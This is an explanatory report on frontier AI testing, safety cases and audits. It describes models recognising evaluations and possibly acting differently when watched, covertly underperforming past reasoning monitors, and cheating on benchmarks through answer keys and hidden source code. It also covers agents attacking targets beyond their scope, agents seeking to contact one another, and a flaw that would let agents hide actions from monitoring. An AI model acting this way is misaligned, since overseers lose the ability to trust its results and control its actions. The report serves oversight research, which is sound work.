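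Evidence that models recognize tests without being prompted comes from their chain of thought, the reasoning text they write before answering, and from their internal activity. Apollo found that Astra's chain of thought mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum, while GPT-5.5's did so in 27.7% at the high setting. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by Anthropic that found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems on a popular coding benchmark and 16% of a test involving destructive coding, against under 1% of real conversations. Anthropic also reports that its Mythos 5 model doesn't always put such awareness into words.

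A model's awareness of being tested is easier to handle when the model expresses it. At the maximum setting, if testers discarded every run in which Astra mentioned testing, they would lose half their trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a clean result would only double. They can't discard the runs in which a model recognises the test without mentioning it.

Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it measured were not substantial evidence about whether Astra was aligned, because Astra showed awareness of being tested and testing lasted only three days. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

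Other results are more reassuring, because they suggest that models can recognise a test without acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five changed their rate of compliance with requests by more than one percentage point when they believed they were being observed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that when reasoning models say they are being tested, this has little effect on what they do. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour rose modestly and most other results barely changed, according to a passage quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic suggested that wondering about a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would do the same with real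 users.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In AISI's simulated hacking challenges, Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If it attacked outside targets only because it had identified them as fake, the attacks are weaker evidence of danger. AISI doesn't yet know whether this was the reason. It notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then acted outside their permitted scope.

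Testers could once settle such questions by reading a model's chain of thought, but this is becoming harder. When its reasoning was of moderate length, Astra could follow instructions about how to word it 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases, though it caught nearly all of Sol's. Astra was less likely than Sol to break restrictions in OpenAI's other tests, but OpenAI still concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if it underperformed covertly.

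This makes good results ambiguous. In June 2026, METR (2026) found it reassuring that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour quite openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR warned that it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer of these faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. Less than three months later, Astra showed fewer faults in most tests, along with more evaluation awareness and better control of its reasoning. The published tests can't fully establish whether Astra behaves better or has become better at evading detection.

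Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average score cannot show whether a model behaves differently in test-like settings. Over an equal mix of test-like and other settings, a model that behaves perfectly in the first kind and badly in the second scores 50%, as does a model that behaves well half the time everywhere. Testers can tell the two models apart only by giving the same tasks in both kinds of setting and reporting the difference. That difference can reverse a conclusion, as in a worked example where a model schemes in 5% of tests and the company's limit is 10%. If test settings suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, the true rate is 25%, so the model passes the test but exceeds the limit in use.

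The remedy doesn't work for tests that have no realistic everyday version to compare with, such as an elaborate trap. But claims that a model can do something don't depend on this comparison. If a model has written a working exploit in a test, it can write one, whether or not it detected the test. Evaluation awareness most weakens claims that a model rarely misbehaves, which are also the claims a company most wants to make before a release.

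### Counting the cheating

Models that recognise a test can also exploit it. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out which web-research benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it. Testers then have to decide how to score the result, and METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on this decision.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in terms of how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

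| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, though both come from the same model on the same tasks. A company with a threshold of, say, 50 hours could place Sol above or below it, depending on which figure it used.

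None of the rules is clearly right. An exploit that reveals the expected answer doesn't show that the model could have done the work, so counting it as a success overstates the ability the test is meant to measure. Counting it as a failure may understate that ability, because the model might have solved the task without the shortcut. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level. METR didn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend to judge that Sol wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art.

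That was probably a sensible judgement, and METR was open about how it reached it. But it means the most sophisticated measurement in the evaluation contributed little to the conclusion. A written threshold would have to specify the scoring rule in advance, and even then the rule might fail on a model that cheats in a new way.

### Tests that wear out

Even a good test stops working after a while. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024, after expert engineers reviewed 1,699 candidates. Each problem comes from a real bug in open-source software, and a model solves it if its fix passes hidden tests. For a time, SWE-bench Verified was one of the standard measures of progress in coding. Then the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations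 or to flaws in the test.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the hidden tests required details that a correct repair didn't need, such as a function name missing from the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't include. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the full set, so a model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would have scored about 84%, close to what the best models already scored.

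The models had also been trained on some of the problems or their solutions. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions. Google's model did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve without inside knowledge. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It later audited SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were also broken.

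Leaked answers make a model look more capable than it is, and broken tests make it look less capable. If a high score triggers safeguards, leaked answers can trigger them unnecessarily, while broken tests can keep them from being triggered when they are needed. A company can't tell from the score which effect is larger.

Tests also become less useful when models get too good at them. OpenAI has dropped two prompt injection tests because recent models nearly always passed, and it may retire two of the biology tests for its High threshold for the same reason. A 2024 checklist could reasonably have required every developer to run SWE-bench Verified, but by early 2026 they would have been reporting scores on a test that its creator no longer trusted. A rule that requires "a current test of coding ability, with evidence that it still works" would have lasted longer, though somebody has to judge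 the evidence.

### Measuring the right thing

Even with better tests, developers would still have to decide what to measure. Kasirzadeh criticized the first version of Anthropic's safety framework, but several of the criticisms apply more widely. That version defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation directly caused by an AI model, such as thousands of deaths, so its tests covered one model at a time. Kasirzadeh points out that an attacker could combine several models that are each safe alone, and that a model could contribute to a disaster indirectly, through a long chain of causes. Kasirzadeh also found that the framework gave no rigorous justification for its numerical thresholds and relied on red-teaming, which has fundamental limits. Nobody was clearly accountable if the company wrongly classed a dangerous model as safe.

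The point about combinations was rather speculative in 2024 but is less so now. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI began measuring whether its agents try to contact one another without being asked. In one sample of Sol's runs, 43% included speculation about other agents and whether they could be reached, compared with under 4% of Astra's. OpenAI acknowledges that none of its measurements cover communication between agents working for the same user in the same coding tool, although it has seen such communication in internal testing.

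The evaluators NPR interviewed in September 2026 were mostly cautious about what their tests can show. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, finds it very difficult to ensure that results apply much beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford, explained that each step from a single model to a full system to several interacting agents adds sources of variation. This is a reliability problem as well as a validity problem, because two careful teams could get different results without either making a mistake. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement that people are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching.

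The tests still have some value. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. Conrad Stosz, who leads governance at the research nonprofit Transluce, still counts evaluation results among the industry's best evidence on safety, but he described transparency as quite poor overall. Better reporting would let outsiders judge which results deserve weight, though it wouldn't fix the tests themselves.

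### Reporting results so that others can compare them

Outsiders can compare two companies' results only if they know how each company produced its result. They need to know the exact model version, because developers often test a near-final version. They need to know whether safeguards were on, since OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without the filters it uses in production, while Gray Swan tested with safeguards enabled. They also need to know how hard testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, including the tools, computing budget and reasoning setting they used.

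The number of trials and the uncertainty matter as much as the reported rate. In the baseline version of Apollo's data-label test, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. Sol's sample is small, but chance can't plausibly explain so large a gap. AISI's 2 failures in 500 runs are harder to interpret, because the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 1.4%. The evidence on Sol and on Astra's refusals suggests that the scoring rule should be reported too, and Li and colleagues recommend reporting evaluation awareness beside the benchmark score.

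Some of this information is dangerous to publish, such as the questions in a test on biological weapons. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise for papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Researchers would publish their materials where this is safe and show them to a confidential panel where it isn't. If they could do neither, they could still describe the result but couldn't use it to claim that a model is below a danger threshold. A regulator could apply the same principle to companies, so that those that didn't share their materials even confidentially couldn't make the strongest claims.

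The hypothetical company from earlier had promised to give its model 40 hacking tasks and to add filters before any public release if it succeeded at four. Its report might read as follows, again with invented numbers:

> We tested the 3 March version, without refusal training and with all filters off. It had the tools a skilled attacker would have and $2,000 of computing per task, and two engineers spent a week improving the prompts. The model attempted each of 40 tasks once. We discarded no runs and counted cheating as failure. It succeeded at 3 tasks (7.5%, 95% interval 2% to 20%). In 12 of the 40 runs, its output mentioned being tested.

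The model's score is below the threshold of four tasks, or 10%, but the interval extends well above it. If the tasks are a fair sample, a model that can solve 10% of such problems would still score three or fewer about 42% of the time. If the company tested three similar versions of such a model and reported only the lowest score, the chance of a result below the threshold would be about 81%, so the report has to include discarded runs. A stricter rule would compare the upper end of the interval, rather than the score, with the threshold. With only 40 tasks, the model would have to fail all of them to meet that rule.

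## How a safety case links test results to a release decision

The hypothetical company's model broke into 3 of 40 test programs, one short of the threshold. The managers can't decide whether to release it from that result alone. Someone also has to argue that the tasks resemble real attacks, that the testers tried hard enough, and that whatever the model can still do won't lead to serious harm. A **safety case** is this argument in writing, with its evidence attached, so that other people can check it.

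The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and others, including carmakers and healthcare providers, adopted them later (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the paper that recounts this history, uses a definition from Britain's Ministry of Defence, under which the argument must show that "a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment". A company must therefore argue that its model is safe for a particular use and setting. A model that is safe behind filters, for vetted customers, may be dangerous if anyone can download it.

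### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a top claim, which names the system, its use and the harm at issue. The company might claim that offering its 3 March version to the public wouldn't create an unacceptable risk of severe harm through cyberattacks. It then has to define "severe". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines it as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Clymer and colleagues, whose 2024 proposal for AI safety cases was one of the first, set their financial threshold at billions of dollars. Two companies could therefore make identically worded top claims but mean amounts of damage that differ by a factor of about a hundred.

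A safety case breaks its top claim into sub-claims and explains why they would together establish it. Each sub-claim either splits further or rests directly on evidence, such as a test result or an inspection record. A good case also lists the doubts its authors know about.

Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. An evidence box may contain only a reference to data or results, so an author can't present another claim as evidence. Other symbols mark claims as not yet supported or attach a statement of confidence to a single step. In 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation. Published examples for AI are much smaller than real cases. Anthropic called its 2024 examples sketches and estimated that a full case could easily be hundreds of pages long.

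*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) starts from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. Developers can therefore give different explanations. One may argue that its model can't write working attack code, another that its filters catch requests for such code, and a third that it sells only to security firms it has vetted. A universal test of hacking ability would be central to the first explanation but nearly irrelevant to the third, because that developer already admits that its model can hack.

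Each developer would still have to open every step of its argument to challenge. Unlike a company completing a checklist, it would have to explain why its tests matter, and a reviewer could reject the explanation. The drawback of this flexibility is that someone competent has to read every case, and cases that argue in different ways are hard to compare.

### A small case about cyberattacks

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues published a template for the simplest kind of argument in 2024, in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. It is an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it can't do enough damage, whatever its users ask for. Here is a small case of this kind for the hypothetical company, which wants to release its model without filters:

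| Claim | Support | Known doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A. Attackers could do severe damage with the model only if it can break into software through unknown flaws | A review of past attacks | The model might help in other ways, such as tricking staff into revealing passwords |
| B. A model that could do this in real attacks would succeed at four or more of the 40 tasks (**press hardest here**) | Security experts judged the tasks easier than real attacks | Real attackers can try many targets and need only a few successes |
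| C. The testers drew out the model's full ability | They had an attacker's tools, switched off all filters and spent a week on prompts | The model mentioned being tested in 12 of 40 runs |
| D. The model succeeds at fewer than four tasks | It succeeded at three | Its true success rate could be as high as 20% |

If all four claims hold, the model can't give attackers what they need. A reviewer should examine claim B most closely, because it connects the laboratory results to the outside world. Feakins and colleagues find a gap at this kind of step in the published template. The template supports the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly with evidence, but gives no argument for why that evidence would be enough.

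In the company's case, claim B fails. The company allowed $2,000 of computing per task, so it spent at most $80,000 and got three successes, or about $27,000 each. If real targets resembled the tasks, an attacker with $1 million could expect about 37 successful break-ins. The model is below the threshold, but its high failure rate is a poor reason to call it harmless when trying again is cheap. The company could argue that attackers can already buy similar exploits for less. That may be true, but that argument would need its own evidence.

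Once a more capable model has shown a dangerous ability, its developer can no longer argue inability and has to argue instead that people who want to misuse that ability won't be able to reach it. For example, in August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might meet the Critical cybersecurity threshold in its framework, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In September, OpenAI placed Astra at that level.

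Suppose the company's next model succeeds at 22 of the 40 tasks. The company now wants to offer the public a filtered version and give vetted security firms an unfiltered one. Its new case depends on safeguards and access limits:

| Claim | Support | Known doubt |
|---|---|---|
| E. The filters stop public users from getting working attack code (**press hardest here**) | Ten outside testers spent 50 hours each and got none | Attackers are more numerous, have more time and can share methods |
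| F. Staff will detect and ban anyone who gets past the filters before serious harm occurs | Monitoring records and practice drills | An attack may take less time than the response |
| G. Only trustworthy firms can use the unfiltered version | Identity checks, contracts and usage logs | An employee, or a thief with an employee's password, could misuse it |
| H. Nobody can steal the model and run it without filters | Attempted break-ins by a security firm | A government's hackers may be better than that firm |

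Claim E needs the most scrutiny. All ten attempts failed, but a similar attacker could still have up to a 26% chance of succeeding in 50 hours, and the first person to succeed can post the method online. Claim E should therefore include an estimate of how long the filters are likely to hold, and claim F has to cover what happens after they fail.

A reviewer also has to ask whether the safeguards would fail together. Suppose the filters miss one dangerous request in 100, and the monitoring system misses one in 100 of those that reach it. If the failures are independent, only one dangerous request in 10,000 gets past both. But wording that disguises a request from the filters may also disguise it from the monitoring system, in which case close to one in 100 could get past both. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies on several layers of protection so that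 others can help when one fails. A safety case that relies on such layers needs evidence about how they fail in combination.

The structure also allows partial approval. A reviewer who accepts claims G and H but not E could approve the version for security firms and hold back the public one. However, the case covers only misuse by people. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, Astra sometimes attacked outside targets that nobody had asked it to attack, so a developer would need a separate argument about what the model does without instruction.

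### What AI safety cases lack

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, mainly object that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without most of the method. AI safety cases usually begin once a model exists. The developer tests it, finds nothing bad enough to stop the release, and bases the safety argument on those results. In established industries, engineers start the case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues argue that a plane, for example, is safe to fly because its engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that a test flight without a crash is only one part of the evidence.

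For a frontier model, this would mean recording decisions made long before release, such as whether to filter material about weapons out of the training data, or whether to adopt a new design that might make the model's reasoning harder for people to read. How the company is organised would matter too. Feakins and colleagues criticise a paper from the AI Security Institute for implying that arguments about safety culture matter only for less capable systems, and think the opposite is more plausible.

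They also find that AI safety cases lack the risk management that normally supports the argument. Engineers keep a log of hazards and assign someone to reduce each unacceptable one. They then record the remaining risk, and a named person accepts it or pays for more work. AI developers already do some of this in their system cards and safety frameworks, but they have no agreed list of hazards and few industry standards from which to derive requirements. None of the AI safety-case papers that Feakins and colleagues list had been formally peer reviewed.

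British safety law requires firms to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing a risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. It's unclear whether this rule would help with catastrophes so bad that even a negligible chance seems intolerable, as Feakins and colleagues suggest. If the harm is almost unlimited, almost no precaution is grossly disproportionate, so a developer following the rule would have no point at which to stop.

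The aircraft comparison is also limited because aircraft engineers can often predict how a design change will affect safety, whereas AI developers may have to train the model and test it to find out. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from safety engineering will be hard to apply to AI. Evidence from development can strengthen a safety case, but for now it can't replace much of the testing.

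They are less convincing on standards. They object to a proposal to turn safety-case arguments into hard standards, because a case should stay flexible, yet they also recommend industry standards for particular hazards, like those carmakers use. These positions are compatible if the standard sets how much assurance a hazard needs and the developer chooses how to provide it, but that is closer to the proposal they criticise than they suggest.

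### OpenAI's proposal

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed moving the argument to an earlier stage. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings its own complications.

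The timing follows from the July attack on Hugging Face, which came from agents in an evaluation. A safety case written just before release would have been too late to prevent it. But the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not internal use or release (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*).

The documentation would cover how developers train the model to behave well, contain it and monitor it. Developers would check training tasks for loopholes that reward cheating, and track whether the model recognises tests, with set levels that block further progress. They would attack their own sandboxes, the sealed environments where models run, and store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. If nobody responded to a priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. OpenAI had already adopted something similar in August. When monitoring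 flagged a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Help Net Security reports that the system added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitored.

As 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another OpenAI employee would look for flaws in the safety case, estimate the risk independently and write a dissent report, which the training team would have to answer. The case would then go to senior leaders, including a research head, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom could veto the run. If someone later found a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, OpenAI would activate a plan to pause every affected run.

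Most of this is a list of good practices, not an argument. A company could review its data, test its sandboxes and hold its meetings without stating how much risk remains or why it is acceptable. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi calls the list a great improvement on current practice, but doubts that completing all of it would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, and worries about relying on lists of known risks. thezvi would also treat a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stops it.

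Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested that a developer might have to submit a structured case to regulators before a frontier training run, and might eventually need their approval to start it. This earlier proposal would give governments a larger role than OpenAI's guidelines do, since everyone with a veto under those guidelines works for OpenAI.

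By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its own process and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. Its leaders then proposed an industry-wide rule requiring companies to show that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the rule.

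### Arguing toward the answer you want

The people who write a safety case usually want to release the model. They know the conclusion before they start, so they can collect the evidence that supports it and explain away the rest. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", a document written to justify a decision somebody has already made.

OpenAI's dissent report is one response. Clymer and colleagues suggested a stronger one, a "risk case" that argues the system is dangerous and goes to the reviewers alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, and that the people who invented risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't settle whether a risk case would help with AI, where far fewer people have experience of what goes wrong. A critic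 who reports to the same managers as the people who wrote the safety case may not argue very hard against it. Outside reviewers can help. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements in November with four groups whose assessments it describes as "complementing our safety cases".

Ryan Greenblatt's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025) argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning, and that developers should instead focus on gathering evidence and publish risk reports. A risk report estimates how large the danger is. It can be good even if the estimate is high, whereas a safety case fails unless its conclusion is that the system is safe enough.

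Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing badly made safety cases. Engineers who build a case properly collect evidence about risk throughout development and base the argument on what they find. This is a fair description of good practice, but the company still has an incentive to conclude that the system is safe enough, because it can't release the system otherwise.

Risk reports have the opposite weakness, because a company can publish a frank estimate that the risk is high and release the model anyway. The better choice probably depends on whether anyone can stop the release. If nobody can, demanding a safety case mostly encourages the company to sound confident, and an honest risk report is more useful. If a regulator or an independent board can refuse, the safety case is better, because the developer has to prove its claim and can't release the model if the evidence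 is unclear. The two can also overlap. METR was able to dispute part of Anthropic's risk report because the company had set out enough of its reasoning and data for an outsider to examine.

### Putting a number on confidence

Anthropic would ideally like a safety case to end in a bound on the probability of catastrophe. Such a number would be useful, but hardly anyone knows how to justify one. Suppose a top claim needs five sub-claims to be true. Someone who is 95% sure of each should be only about 77% sure of the top claim, if the doubts are independent. The 95% figures may themselves be little more than guesses, so the calculation can give a precise answer with little evidence to support it.

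One reply is that a safety case can be useful without a figure for overall risk. Most AI safety cases so far use qualitative arguments, and Feakins and colleagues note that safety engineers accept these too. The hypothetical company can't calculate an overall figure, but its reviewers can see that claim E is weaker than claim G and ask for more work on the filters. That helps them improve the safeguards, but it helps less with deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which somebody still has to judge.

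### Keeping a case current

A safety case can also be sound when its authors sign it and wrong a month later. OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October after tightening its defences. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in its internal systems earlier in the year. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this. Any case that relied on complete monitoring before then would have been wrong, and its authors might not have known.

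The remedy in safety engineering is to keep updating the case while the system is in use. Tim Kelly, who developed much of the method, complained in 2008 about "shelf-ware", cases that nobody opens after approval. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to keep adding evidence from monitoring after release and to revise the argument when the evidence changes.

To make this operational, a company could write down in advance what would invalidate each claim. The hypothetical company's claim about its filters might lapse after 90 days, or as soon as someone publishes a way around them. Its claim about vetted firms might lapse if one of them loses control of an account. When a claim lapses, the company would have to support it with new evidence within a fixed number of days or withdraw the version of the model that depends on it. Withdrawal works only while the company runs the model on its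 own computers. If it has let people download the model, it can update the safety case but can't take the model back.

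## How outsiders can verify a developer's process

Most of the evidence in a safety case comes from the company that wants to release the model. If the company reports that ten testers failed to get past the filters, readers can't tell from the document whether ten testers tried. In an audit, someone other than the developer examines such claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that published information can't replace audits, because many of the important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

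An auditor can ask whether a process exists, whether the company followed it, and whether it was good enough. The hypothetical company, for example, requires ten outside testers to each spend 50 hours attacking the filters before a release. To confirm that this process exists, the auditor reads the policy, checks that the head of safety knows who must sign, and sees where the company stores the results, which might take an afternoon. To check whether the company followed the rule, the auditor needs the testers' contracts, their session logs and a sign-off dated before the release. To judge whether the rule was good enough, the auditor needs to know how long real attackers would persist, and probably has to attack the filters too.

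A company can do well on the first two questions and badly on the third if it carefully follows a rule that is too weak. It can also skip its own procedure and release a model that happens to be safe.

Certificates mainly answer the first question. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, and accredited bodies certify companies that meet it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes it as a standard that audits whether management processes exist. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates that cover model development as well as products. Certifiers normally look at some records, so a certificate is also weak evidence that the processes run, but it isn't evidence that a particular model's filters work.

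The third question is the hardest, partly because Brundage and colleagues find no generally accepted criteria for frontier AI that are detailed enough to audit against. If auditors can only compare a company with its own policy, they will have to approve a company that follows a lax one.

### Checking one claim

Suppose the hypothetical company announces that "the released model passed its misuse tests". The claim could be false in several ways, and an auditor needs different evidence to catch each one.

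Readers can use the **public report** to catch a claim that the company's own figures don't support, but not a false statement that is consistent with everything else in the report. They might learn, for example, that the testers attacked an earlier version, or that only four of them finished. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what such reports should disclose about an evaluation, including how the company ran it and how the result affected decisions. Such disclosure matters because companies often test something other than what the public gets. OpenAI notes that its published results on Astra's hacking ability reflect a special access tier and "not the default production configuration". Testing that tier is a sensible way to measure what the model can do, but without the note, readers could easily have taken the results for a description of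 the public product.

Raw transcripts can expose bad grading. The auditor might find a session where the model supplied an exploit in six harmless-looking pieces and the grader passed each piece. The auditor might also find that some testers spent most of their 50 hours waiting for the system to respond. But if the company hired twelve testers and handed over only the ten sets of transcripts that looked good, those ten would look like the full set to the auditor.

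**Repeat runs** can expose a result that came from luck or selection. Suppose the company reports that 2 of 1,000 attack prompts succeeded. The auditor reruns 200 of them, chosen at random, and 9 succeed. At the reported rate, the auditor should expect less than one success, and the chance of nine or more is below one in a billion. Either the original test or the model the auditor received must be different in some way. The auditor should also try new attacks, since the company may have trained the model to refuse the old ones. Repeat runs won't help if the company gives the auditor a better-protected copy than it gives customers.

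Internal records can expose changes and omissions. A configuration log might show that engineers loosened a filter three days before release because customers had complained about refusals. Other records might show two discarded test rounds, or a sign-off that came before the results.

**Staff interviews** can expose things nobody wrote down. An engineer might mention that a manager told the testers which subjects to avoid, or that managers had set the release date before the meeting that was supposed to decide it. Auditors can also learn from interviews which records to ask for. Interviews depend on staff being willing to talk, so whistleblower protection affects how much an audit can find.

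After these checks, the auditor may conclude that the claim is true but the tests were too easy. A company that forged its logs and coached its staff might still go undetected.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues turn this kind of progression into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Time | Access | Auditors | What a reader may conclude |
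|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with filters on and off; some documents about that system | One organisation or small team that discloses its conflicts of interest | The tested system has no glaring problems, if the company's statements are true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of logs, unredacted safety cases, decision records, interviews | Accredited organisations with varied income and cooling-off periods for staff | In the areas sampled, the company did what it claimed |
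| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, and any system, process or decision | Several accredited auditors, with money from a source other than the company | Most corner-cutting and any major undisclosed training run would have come to light |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Several teams that share no dependencies, probably with government involvement | The claims hold even if the company tried to deceive the auditors |

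The assurance level describes confidence in a finding, regardless of how favourable the finding is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

At AAL-1, auditors might report that three weeks of testing through an API found "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". Failing to find this ability doesn't show that the system lacks it. At AAL-2, they could report that they had reproduced the company's evaluations and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. They would probably catch sloppiness and selective reporting, but they could miss a sophisticated fraud or a problem in a system they didn't sample.

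Higher levels cover more of the company because an accurate audit of one system can give a misleading picture of the whole. For example, a developer may control its public chatbot well but give an internal research model far broader permissions. Or it may protect its public service well but leave the files containing the model's weights exposed to theft, and an audit of the service's filters would miss that larger danger.

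Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, though some other industries wouldn't call an AAL-1 engagement an audit. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. They estimate costs of $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels, all with very high uncertainty. Several authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they know the work well but also stand to gain from more of it. The scheme applies to models whose weights the developer keeps private.

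**AEF-1** is a voluntary standard for individual evaluations, written by the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. Evaluators can use it as a checklist to show that they had a basic level of independence, access and transparency. They must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer, and their payment can't depend on the result. They should choose their own methods and decide what counts as success. For every model assessment, SecureBio follows a set of practices that builds on AEF-1.

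AEF-1 does more to get evaluation conditions disclosed than to improve them. SecureBio got only four days to evaluate Astra, so it narrowed its assessment and published the shortfall. A reader can therefore discount the result, but the standard didn't get SecureBio more time. AEF-1 also leaves out much of what an auditor would need for the second audit question. According to Bodkin and colleagues, it covers access to systems, data and documentation, but doesn't require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system.

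### METR's six days at OpenAI

The most detailed public example of deep access followed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's premises for six days instead of the two they had planned.

On the first visit, OpenAI gave the investigators transcripts it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and by the second visit there were about 285. After METR pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts for the third visit (some of them duplicates), chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. Altogether, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, plus more than 70,000 messages and files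 from the board. They also spoke to nine researchers in some depth. The extra visits corrected mistakes. For example, the investigators had thought that "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

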